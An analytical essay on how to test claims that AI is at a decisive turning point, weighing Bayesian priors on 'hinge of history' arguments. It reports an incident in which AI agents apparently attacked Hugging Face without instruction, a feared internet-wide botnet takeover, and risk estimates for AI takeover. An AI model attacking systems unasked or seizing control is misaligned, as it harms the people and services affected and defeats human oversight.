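# How to test claims that the present is a decisive turning point in AI development

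## What does it mean to say that AI is at a decisive turning point now?

A turning-point claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that the present, within stated dates, is the period that decides the later course of AI development. Prominent researchers and company executives have made such claims since 2025, and some have asked governments to act on them. The idea behind these claims is much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once people had built a single "ultraintelligent" machine, they would never have to invent anything else. Vernor Vinge took up the argument in a 1983 essay and predicted a "singularity", a transition past which people today cannot see. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) traces the current alarm to Vinge's essay and through it to Good. Good and Vinge were writing about a future event, but some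 of the people who now use their vocabulary say that it has begun.

### Four claims and their dates

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, opened his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025) with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Fortune (2025) took the sentence to mean that AI had begun to improve itself. The rest of the essay is milder. Altman calls the help that researchers get from AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. He describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" and expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

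In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), CEO of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. He asked the industry to slow down, partly because of an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. On 12 September, the day the essay came out, Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly agreed that the companies "need to pace the frontier".

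A few days later Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, spoke privately to members of Congress. This was apparently the briefing for senators that, as The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports, Sanders had called for 16 September. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which took the quotation from NBC News. He was estimating the time left to act, not the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. On that he said only that many researchers now expect it within a few years.

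The most careful of the four statements is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. It describes a loop in which AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, in effect enlarging the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. The authors name four frictions that could stop the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as training runs of three months or more. They find the evidence preliminary and mixed, though on balance consistent with an explosion, partly because of a calculation in which progress after full automation speeds up tenfold in about a year and a half. They conclude that automation has not yet raised productivity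 to the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Stan's (2026) press report of 28 September took its headline, *The window for action may close*, from the paper's closing warning about what happens once an explosion begins.

### Three terms that people run together

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. This definition doesn't specify how fast the change happens or how the AI works internally.

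Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They acknowledge in a note that nobody has yet turned this definition into a precise test. AI could become transformative without an explosion, over thirty years of ordinary improvement. An explosion could also happen inside a few companies and take a long time to affect farms and hospitals.

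The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion because people use it in both a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. In the strict sense, AI systems do all the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, refers to "full" recursive self-improvement and to systems that can fully build their own successors, and Scientific American quoted the company as saying at the time, "We are not there yet." Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) dropped the word "full" and defined the term as AI systems that build, test and improve themselves. Three months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. His statement is consistent with the company's June position only if he meant the loose sense.

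People can agree that AI helps to build AI and still disagree about what would follow from it. Klainerman, a mathematician and a sceptic, accepts that AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, within a framework that humans had designed and that it could not alter. He also accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own coding software and tests each change on programming benchmarks, and that AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that engineers use to train its underlying language model. But he denies that any of this comes close to an improvement that keeps itself going. Chan and colleagues call what he finds missing "self-sustaining acceleration", a term from work on the economics of AI. It means that AI progress speeds up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or computing power. They treat it as a necessary condition for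 an explosion driven by software alone.

### Four claims inside one

"AI is at a decisive turning point" bundles together at least four propositions:

1. Pace: the speed of AI progress has changed.
2. Feedback: the change will sustain itself, because AI's own contribution keeps it going.
3. Transformation: the effects will remake society, and not just the AI industry.
4. Leverage: choices made now matter far more than choices made later.

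The claim that AI is at a turning point can be about pace, feedback, transformation or leverage, and each needs its own evidence. A claim about pace needs measurements of successive models that show a visible break in their trend. A claim about feedback needs data on how much research AI does inside AI companies and how much faster the next model arrives as a result, and most of the useful data is held by those companies. Transformation would appear in output, employment and scientific results outside AI. Leverage is harder to test because it compares what a decision would change today with what the same effort would change in 2035, and no data exists yet for 2035.

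A person can consistently accept the proposition about pace and reject the other three. An economist, for example, might agree that models improved faster in 2026 than in 2023, but think this happened because companies bought more chips and hired more people, and expect the pace to drop back when spending levels off. She might see that AI writes software and proves theorems, but notice that building sites and courtrooms run much as they did. She might also expect the governments of 2035 to understand AI better than today's do and to have no less power over it. Klainerman's position is close to this. He calls the recent results in mathematics a dizzying run of achievements, but expects humans to keep making the major improvements in AI that need new ideas. Unlike the economist, he concedes that AI already has a major impact on society.

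Feedback might also bring little transformation, and even a large transformation might leave today's choices with little leverage. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. Altman expects an enormous transformation but describes society as resilient, quick to adapt and able to learn from its mistakes. On that view, people can repair a poor 2026 choice in 2030, so leverage is low.

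People can also accept the stronger of the four claims without accepting the weaker ones. Chan and colleagues call the progress of the last few years "rapid but largely steady" and think an explosion would be a departure from it. They see no great break in pace so far, but they still regard preparation as urgent because a threshold may be close. Amodei says the break has already happened, although Clark, a co-founder of Amodei's company, put his name to the steadier description in the same month. Both descriptions can be right if the break is only a few months old and hardly shows in a record of several years, but then Amodei has only a few months of evidence.

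Amodei does argue that acting now has leverage. He says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, he argues, so an extra year or two would now allow useful safety research. This is a fair reason to think that extra time is more valuable in 2026 than it was in 2023, but it doesn't show that it is more valuable than it will be in 2028, when researchers will presumably be able to learn even more from the models. To show that, he needs the further premise that humans may have lost control of events by 2028, which depends on feedback. If the feedback turns out to be weak, he loses most of his case for acting now.

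### A year, a decade or a century

The period a claim covers determines what we can test. Hinton's claim is about a single year, which ends around September 2027. By then we will know what Congress did, but we may not know whether the chance has gone, since the damage can appear years later. Amodei's fear about the botnet is easier to check, because evaluators can measure whether agents have that capability without waiting for an attack.

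Over a decade, economists can track growth and employment through several generations of models, but governments would have to decide before the results are in. Almost no one who hears a claim about a century will live to see it tested, so the argument must rely on history and on general reasoning about how often decisive periods occur. The same is true of the debate over what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the hinge of history, the most consequential period of all. If 2027 is the decisive year, then this is the decisive century, so the claim about the year can't be more probable than the claim about the century.

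| Claim | Pace | Feedback | Transformation | Leverage | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | No break, a smooth curve | Begun, in "larval" form | Yes, in the 2030s | Weak | Under way in 2025, with effects over decades |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Yes, since about summer 2026 | Starting | Yes, with most major diseases cured in 5–10 years | Strong | 6–12 months for the botnet danger |
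| Hinton in NDTV Profit, September 2026 | No direct statement | Yes, AI designs better AI | Implied by superintelligence | Strong | About a year |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Largely steady so far | Not self-sustaining yet, threshold probably near | Possible, uncertain | Strong if an explosion begins | The next few years |

Altman's sentence sounds the most dramatic of the four, but his essay commits him to the least. The wording of such claims also changes with the occasion. Amodei signed an open letter, which Clark reprinted, saying that the leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research. That is weaker than his own January 2026 essay, which argued, according to Semafor's summary, that world-transforming AI could be two years away. The essay's claim is about transformation and points to early 2028, so anyone testing Amodei's forecast has to specify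 which claim they mean.

The statements of late 2026 mostly make the earlier ones more precise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated his claim in November and called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He again rejected a pause and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which implies that he thinks it has not yet arrived. As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this almost useless. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of the runaway process from a critical level of capability, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström shares Amodei's sense of danger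 but wants development to stop altogether, so people who agree about the turning point can still disagree about how to respond.

Hinton has shortened his timeline. In November he said that he had been warning of machines smarter than humans within ten years, until he heard the researcher Paul Christiano speak of the next 18 months, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*. Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, meant a takeover, in which AI systems rather than humans decide what happens on Earth. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that Christiano put the risk at about 50% if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the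 November figure is conditional and the September one, as reported, is not.

### How evidence should move an opinion

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The Bayes factor is P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

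Suppose it rains on one night in five, so the prior odds of rain last night are 1 to 4. In the morning the street is wet. The street is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because of burst pipes or cleaning lorries, after 10% of dry ones. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the posterior odds of rain are 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. Now suppose the council washes the street most mornings, so it is also wet after 90% of dry nights. The Bayes factor falls to 1, and seeing a wet street leaves the probability of rain at 20%.

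The same observation can have a different Bayes factor for each of the four propositions. A sharp upward bend in the test scores of new models is much more likely if the pace has changed than if it has not. It is weaker evidence for feedback, since a surge in spending would also bend the curve, and almost no evidence about whether a law passed in 2027 will do more good than one passed in 2032. People who argue from faster progress to the supreme importance of the present also have to multiply the probabilities of each step. If, to use invented figures, pace has a probability of 80%, feedback 50% if pace holds, transformation 60% if both hold, and leverage 50% if all three do, then the whole chain has a probability of 12%, even though each step is at least 50% likely given the ones before it.

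The rule also needs a prior. Weather records can supply one for rain, but no comparable records exist for the period that decides a technology's future. Two people who agree on every measurement and every Bayes factor can still reach very different conclusions because they started with very different priors.

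## How likely is such a claim before any evidence about AI is examined?

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case for a very low prior in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He disputed Parfit's claim, made mostly without argument, that the next few centuries are the most important in human history. MacAskill wanted to know whether people who hope to benefit the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the case for waiting is strong unless the present offers opportunities that won't come back.

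MacAskill therefore measures how influential a time is by the expected good a person could do then by spending a unit of resources directly, excluding any good she could do by investing it. Unused opportunities count, so someone in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's career and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential even if he kept quiet. A hunter-gatherer who had the fate of humanity in his hands and no way of knowing it lived at what MacAskill calls a "pivotal" time, but he had little influence because of his ignorance. This notion of influence is close to the one in the proposition about leverage in AI.

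The claim MacAskill tests is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to have an astronomical number of members. "Among the most influential" can mean, for example, in the top million. His argument runs as follows:

1. Before looking at any evidence, a person should reason as if she were a random member of all the observers in her class. This is the self-sampling assumption, which MacAskill takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
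2. It follows that in a population of n people, her prior for being one of the m people with the most of any quality is m/n. A Scot's prior for being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.
3. The future population may be vast. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and even a billion people per century would then add up to ten thousand trillion. If humanity settles a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, the figure is a trillion trillion.
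4. Suppose that only a hundred trillion people are to come. The prior for being among the million most influential is 1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000, or 1 in 100 million.

By Bayes' rule, raising the odds from about 1 to 100 million to 1 to 9, a probability of 1 in 10, takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. (A footnote in his paper wrongly defines the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, but his calculation uses the correct formula.) For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians in the tradition of Harold Jeffreys call a Bayes factor of 100 "decisive".

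In 2020 the available evidence fell far short of that. Some people believed the claim because they thought the risk of human extinction was unusually high and would later fall. Others, including Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected the first superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, to determine the values that would govern the rest of history. MacAskill described the support for both views as informal arguments about future events, and said few outside critics had examined these arguments closely. He saw no reason to give them much more weight than one well-run trial.

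### The deck in perfect order

A tiny prior probability does not by itself make a claim unbelievable. A shuffled deck of cards can have about 10<sup>68</sup> orders. Someone who deals the cards face up and sees a jumbled sequence should believe what she sees, even though the prior probability of that exact sequence was about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>.

Suppose instead that the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in one suit after another. This sequence had the same prior probability, but now she should suspect that nobody shuffled the deck. Say there is a one-in-a-million chance that the dealer forgot to shuffle a new pack. Then the probability of getting perfect order because the dealer forgot is about 1 in a million, while the probability of getting it by luck is 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>. MacAskill calls a result "fishy" when it is improbable on the standard account but likely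 on some other account that isn't wildly improbable.

He thinks that the conclusion "I live at the most influential time ever" is fishy in this sense, because faulty reasoning would produce it so easily. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thinker has a 1% chance of reasoning badly about such questions, and that bad reasoning leads to this conclusion one time in a thousand. She then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching it wrongly. If the prior is 1 in 100 million, she is a thousand times more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. Her error rate also means that the fact that she reached the conclusion can't have a Bayes factor above 100,000, however good the argument looks to her.

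MacAskill suspects the real error rate is high. People see present events more vividly than past or future ones, and those who want more action against extinction, himself included, have a motive to overstate the danger. He quotes Li Si, a minister of the Qin state in ancient China, who urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

However, fishiness mainly weakens claims that were already extremely improbable. With the same error rate of 1 in 100,000 but a prior of 1 in 50, the thinker would be right almost every time she reached the conclusion.

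### Will later people be better placed?

MacAskill's other argument, which needs no prior, is that influence has risen with knowledge and knowledge should keep rising, so the people to whom we could pass our resources will probably be more influential than we are. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw bred mice. He knew nothing of asteroid strikes and took slavery and torture for granted, and he would have done better to leave his money to us than to spend it on the causes he favoured. The gap between us and people in 1920 or 1970 is smaller, but the idea of a nuclear winter dates from the 1980s, and philosophers took up the ethics of future populations seriously only after Parfit's 1984 book.

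The inductive argument has the same limit here as it had against Amodei's case for acting in 2026: it fails if people lose control of events in the meantime. Four centuries of rising influence cannot refute a prediction that people will lose control, because that loss would end the trend. MacAskill leaves the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in out of his measure of influence and treats it separately, as a discount on the future. This suits an economic model, but it means the inductive argument leaves out the risk that alarms people about AI.

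*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) identifies a different weakness in MacAskill's measure, the unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent winning over new altruists as investment, so it adds nothing to a period's influence. Yet he lists the chance to shape lasting values in 1600, for instance through religious institutions, as if it were direct spending. Mogensen asks what principle separates the two. One natural answer is that investment means using resources for a distant payoff, but then everything a person does for the far future is investment, and MacAskill's measure counts none of it. If a parliament founded a safety inspectorate in 2027, the same problem would arise, because the inspectorate would act immediately and also build the means for later action.

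Mogensen argues that even a clear upward trend would not justify waiting to spend. Someone choosing between spending and investing has to compare how much good each would do today. If both amounts have risen together since 1600, the rise is no reason to wait. He also points out that MacAskill's trend makes us the most influential people so far, a privileged position that MacAskill should doubt under the self-sampling assumption.

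### Does the prior have to be so low?

In an online discussion with MacAskill, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, proposed using a Jeffreys prior instead. This is a standard choice in statistics for an event whose chance per trial is unknown. After n trials without success, it gives the next trial a chance of 0.5/(n + 1). If each century is a trial, and none of the 2,000 centuries of modern humans so far was decisive, the chance that the next one will be is about 1 in 4,000. This calculation doesn't use the size of the future population, so a long future no longer drives the prior towards zero.

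MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring. If early people are more likely to be influential, he says, the reasons should be treated as evidence and kept out of the prior. He also objects that the answer depends on the reference class. Counting from the start of civilisation 100 centuries ago raises the chance to 1 in 202, about twenty times higher. He adds that the method can assign inconsistent probabilities to different hypotheses, and that it would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. He is right about the prediction, since a Jeffreys prior gives only about a 1.3% chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a success. Finally, he objects that Ord treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". This is the easiest objection to answer, because extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once and ends the series of trials,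 whereas the birth of a very funny person doesn't stop funnier ones from coming later.

Mogensen accepts the self-sampling assumption for the sake of argument and still gets a much higher probability. He observes that MacAskill's wording builds in survival, because it allows us to be at the hinge only if a vast population follows us. Parfit, by contrast, meant a time of danger that humanity might not survive. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would also know that humanity will not go extinct soon.

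To repair this, Mogensen requires only that the *expected* future population be astronomical. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions and counting those now alive. For each possible N, the prior of being among the million most influential is 1/N, so the overall prior is the average of 1/N across the possible futures, E(1/N). It is tempting to use 1/E(N), one divided by the average population, but the two can differ enormously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion follow:

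1/E(N) ≈ 1 / (0.9 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−18</sup>

E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 10<sup>−18</sup> ≈ 1/77,000

The correct figure is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher, and almost all of it comes from the future in which everybody dies soon.

Mogensen's mathematics is right, but it gives believers only limited help. Raising a prior of 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600. The prior also depends directly on the assumed 10% chance that this is the last generation. If that chance is 0.1%, the prior falls to 1 in 7.7 million. Choosing between 10% and 0.1% requires judging how dangerous nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are, so the resulting prior already relies on evidence.

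### The argument from abnormal growth

The self-sampling assumption leaves out everything a person knows about when she lives. For example, she knows that the world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which cannot last. Even at 2% a year, output would multiply by 1.02<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>86</sup>, in 10,000 years. MacAskill calculates that this would be 10<sup>19</sup> times the present world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be limited to a short period of history, which includes the present.

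MacAskill considers the strongest opposing argument to be one he credits to the economist Robin Hanson, which is that when technology advances quickly, people run through possible inventions faster and are more likely to hit one that settles the future. He concedes that anyone who gives even a 10% chance to the most influential time falling in a period of unusually high growth should give at least a 10% chance to the present being among the most influential 10,000 years. He also concedes that a single group can now affect all of humanity, because humanity still lives on one planet, is small compared with what it might become, and can communicate almost instantly. He says this should substantially raise our estimate of the probability that the present is unusually influential.

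He does not accept that this century stands out from those around it. Humanity might stay on Earth for thousands of years, and growth could continue at a slower rate for much of that time. Spreading the 10% evenly over a hundred centuries gives each one a probability of 1 in 1,000. He adds that rapid change makes long-range plans less reliable, which reduces the influence of people who care about the distant future.

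MacAskill's position is therefore more moderate than his figure of 1 in 100 million suggests. He thinks that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, and he doubts only that they are alive today. His practical question also covers only a period of that length, since nobody can reliably send money a million years ahead. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, supposes that the next 1,000 years contain one 20-year period in which altruists should spend their savings. The prior that we are in that period is 20/1,000, or 1 in 50, which is low enough to justify scepticism but high enough for ordinary evidence to overcome.

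### The temporal Copernican principle

Freddie deBoer's essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle* turns the same intuition into a rule for commentators, especially those who write about AI. In cosmology, the Copernican principle states that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged position. By analogy, deBoer wants writers to assume that they do not live in a particularly important period unless they have extraordinary evidence that they do. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and he assumes they will last another 50,000. He writes that a 100-year life covers 0.33% of those 300,000 years, so it probably misses the most important part. The correct figure is 0.033%, which would strengthen his argument.

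He anticipates the reply that our period is technologically special. He says that growth slowed around 1970 and that sanitation, electricity and flight changed life far more than the iPhone did. He also notes that only about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now.

Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that the right calculation depends on the kind of event. Asteroids strike at random in calendar time, so deBoer's 0.033% is correct for them. The greatest playwright in history could be anyone, so the chance that she lives in a given period depends on how many people live in it, which gives about 7% for the present. New weapons and machines come with technical and economic advance, and a large share of that advance has happened recently. World output was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now. Using a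 logarithmic scale, Alexander puts about 20% of all economic progress within deBoer's lifetime. With a measure of productivity he gets 15%, which he takes as the prior for the most important invention so far falling within one lifetime. Since there have been two changes on the scale of the farming and industrial revolutions, he doubles it to about 30% for another one.

Alexander's classification is more convincing than his numbers. A tripling of output accounts for a fifth of all proportional growth only if the world economy has grown about 243-fold (3<sup>5</sup>) in total. The human population alone has grown roughly a thousandfold since before farming, and people have also become much richer. If the true multiple is nearer 20,000, the share is about 11%. Alexander accepts an error of a factor of two or three, and even a third of his estimate would be about 300 times deBoer's corrected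 figure.

Alexander is also estimating something different from what deBoer denies. A third great economic revolution could happen in our lifetimes without making this the most important period in history, since a fourth might follow and matter more. Alexander's 30% is a prior for transformation, so it has little bearing on leverage. He also gives priors little weight. He writes that the prior for being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but that a person who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should forget that number at once.

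### Who has to prove what

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that people who find such claims "too wild" to believe have a simple comparison in mind that makes the claims look improbable. When a founder says her company will be the next Google, for example, they think of all the start-ups that were not. Such a comparison supplies a prior, which determines how strong the evidence for the claim must be.

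To estimate the prior that this is the most important century, he starts with the number of centuries. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000, depending on how one defines a human. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions, and the prior drops below 1 in 10 million. Like MacAskill's critics, he then considers what we know about our place in time. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, and people have already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. It seems reasonable to him to put a 10% chance on people launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years. That gives any one century a chance of about 1 in 1,000, the same figure that follows from MacAskill's concession about growth.

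Karnofsky's estimate is 15% to 30%. He reaches the lower part of that range by multiplying three probabilities: about two in three that AI able to automate scientific progress arrives by 2100, at least one in two that humans then stop being the main force in world events, and at least one in two that whatever replaces them can create a civilisation lasting billions of years. The product is about 17%, which he admits is around a hundred times his prior. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes a Bayes factor of about 176, and moving to 30% takes about 428. Both factors exceed what Jeffreys called decisive, though they are tens of thousands of times smaller than the one MacAskill's standard requires.

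A weak point in Karnofsky's case is that the 10% probability he gives to a galactic civilisation within 10,000 years is his own judgement, not based on an observed frequency. A reader who prefers 0.1% would face a burden of proof a hundred times heavier. Karnofsky also discloses that several of the reports he relies on came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he was then co-chief executive.

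### Seventy years without success

A narrower claim, about when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers, has a more ordinary kind of prior than a claim about the importance of centuries. People have tried to build thinking machines since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and 70 years later they have not automated AI research. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns a record of this kind into a probability.

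Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + k failures is likewise 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next k years all fail, given that the first n did. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

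P(success in the next k years) = k / (n + k + 1)

With n = 70 and k = 10, the result is 10/81, or about 12%. For the four years left until the end of 2030, it is 4/75, or about 5%. Neither number depends on benchmarks, models or company announcements.

With n = 0, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first decade, which was much too high for the researchers at Dartmouth. Tom Davidson found a similar problem in 2021 when he applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). His *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (Open Philanthropy) defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the full report, he found "severe problems" with Laplace's calculation and replaced it with a family of rules that includes Laplace's as a special case.

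A member of the family has four inputs, as Open Philanthropy's text sets out. The first-trial probability is the chance of success at the first attempt, before any failures. The number of "virtual successes" controls how fast failures lower the estimate: the larger it is, the less each failure counts. The start time fixes when failures begin to count at all, and the trial definition fixes what one attempt is. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability f, the formula becomes

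P(success in the next k trials) = k / (n + k + 1/f − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. With an illustrative f of 1/300, the chance for the next ten years falls from 12% to under 3%.

The choice of start date is just as disputable. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains the choice of 1956 by arguing that if nobody was seriously trying to build AGI before then, we learn little from its absence in earlier years. But one could also start with Alan Turing's theory of computation or with the breakthrough of deep learning, the method behind today's systems. The table shows the chance of success in the ten years from 2026.

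| Count failures from | Years without success | Laplace's rule (f = 1/2) | f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of civilisation | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Turing's paper on computable numbers, 1936 | 90 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Dartmouth conference, 1956 | 70 | 12% | 2.6% |
| Spread of backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, 1986 | 40 | 20% | 2.9% |
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 40% | 3.1% |

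Under Laplace's rule, the estimate depends heavily on the start date. It is 40% if the real effort began in 2012 and 10% if it began in 1936. With a low first-trial probability, all the dates from 1936 to 2012 give nearly the same answer, because a few dozen failures barely affect someone who expected hundreds. The very early start date changes the estimate greatly in both columns, but this is partly because effort is counted in years. Karnofsky notes that Davidson also measured effort in researchers' time and in computing power. On those measures, the coming decades contain a large part of all the effort ever made, even if the attempt began with civilisation. For example, if research effort grew by 10% a year, the next ten years would contain about 1.6 times as much as all previous years combined.

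Karnofsky reports that Davidson's best guesses in 2021 were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1–18%), 13% by 2060 (3–25%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%). Laplace's rule, applied to the 65 years without AGI up to 2021, would have given 15/81, or 19%, by 2036, just above the top of Davidson's range. His figures are now of historical interest because they use only what an observer could have known in 2021 about the length and scale of the effort to build AGI, and the scale has since changed. But they show that an observer in 2021 who ignored everything AI could do had no reason to dismiss the possibility of AGI within 15 years.

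Some readers reject the whole method. One commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines* called it "useless" and objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a definite probability that governs all later ones. This is a sound criticism of the model, because research accumulates and a year of work in 2026 is very different from one in 1957. But the alternatives to a crude model are an unstated hunch or no prior at all. The results range from about 1% to 40% for any start in the last century, which shows how little precision to expect.

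### A different prior for each claim

The next table compares these claims. The last column gives the Bayes factor that would bring each to even odds.

| Claim | Prior | Basis | Bayes factor for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given person is among the million most influential of 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million | MacAskill | 100 million |
| The same for those still to come, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | Mogensen's method | 77,000 |
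| The most influential person of 100 trillion is alive today | 1 in 12,500 | Self-sampling, 8 billion alive | 12,500 |
| This century is the most important for launching a galactic civilisation | 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky | 1,000 |
| The 20 years to spend savings, out of the next 1,000, are now | 1 in 50 | *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* | 49 |
| AI research is automated within ten years | 12% | Laplace's rule from 1956 | 7 |
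| A revolution on the scale of farming or industry comes in our lifetime | 30% | Alexander | 2.3 |

The third row corrects a possible misreading of MacAskill's example. His 1 in 100 million is the chance that a particular reader is among the million most influential of a hundred trillion people, but a turning-point claim is about a period. About 8 billion people are alive now, so the chance that the single most influential person is one of them is 8,000 times higher. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, though, even the claim about the period has a prior below 1 in 100 trillion.

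The narrow claims and the grand ones also constrain each other. Suppose someone gives 12% to the automation of AI research within ten years and 1 in 12,500 to the present being the most influential time. For both numbers to hold, she must believe that automation, if it comes, has less than about a 1 in 1,500 chance of making this the decisive time. With a trillion trillion future people, the limit is around 1 in 15 trillion. MacAskill accepts a conclusion of this sort. He finds the claim about influence so improbable that he also rejects the Bostrom and Yudkowsky account of superintelligence. The commentary on his paper mentions the opposite response, that a prior may be at fault if it makes a coherent story about a technology all but impossible before anyone has looked at the technology. On this second view, most of the disagreement is about how likely automated research, if it comes, would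 be to fix the future for good, which Laplace's rule cannot estimate.

Claims about a single year should start with an even lower probability. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, that AI research will be automated in the next twelve months. Hinton's estimate that lawmakers have about a year is a stronger claim, because it requires the chance to act to disappear in that year, and automation could arrive without that happening. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 would raise the probability of the ten-year claim from 12% to 58% and that of the one-year claim from 1.4% to about 12%. The same evidence would raise a reader's chance of being among the million most influential people in history from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million.

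## Do these claims assume what they set out to prove?

A prior of 12%, or of 1 in 12,500, can rise only if someone brings evidence. Critics object that much of what believers bring can't count, because the believers have already assumed that a turning point is near. The objection covers four different faults:

- calling the present pivotal because of a future event, when the arrival of that event is the point in dispute
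- showing what follows *if* transformative AI is near, and then treating the "if" as established
- choosing evidence because the theory predicts it
- counting every outcome as support, so that slow progress means the window for action is still open and fast progress means it is closing

An argument is circular if nobody would accept one of its premises without already accepting the conclusion. An argument is conditional if it shows only that one thing would follow from another. It is sound if the conclusion follows from the premises and the premises are true.

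### The canyon in the fog

In reply to Amodei's call to slow down, Häggström imagined a driver in thick fog who knows she is somewhere near the Grand Canyon. She is doing 90 km/h, and Amodei advises her to drop to about 50. Häggström's argument is:

1. We are close to a precipice and cannot see where it is.
2. A driver in that position can go over the edge at 50 km/h as well as at 90.
3. Therefore we must stop the car.

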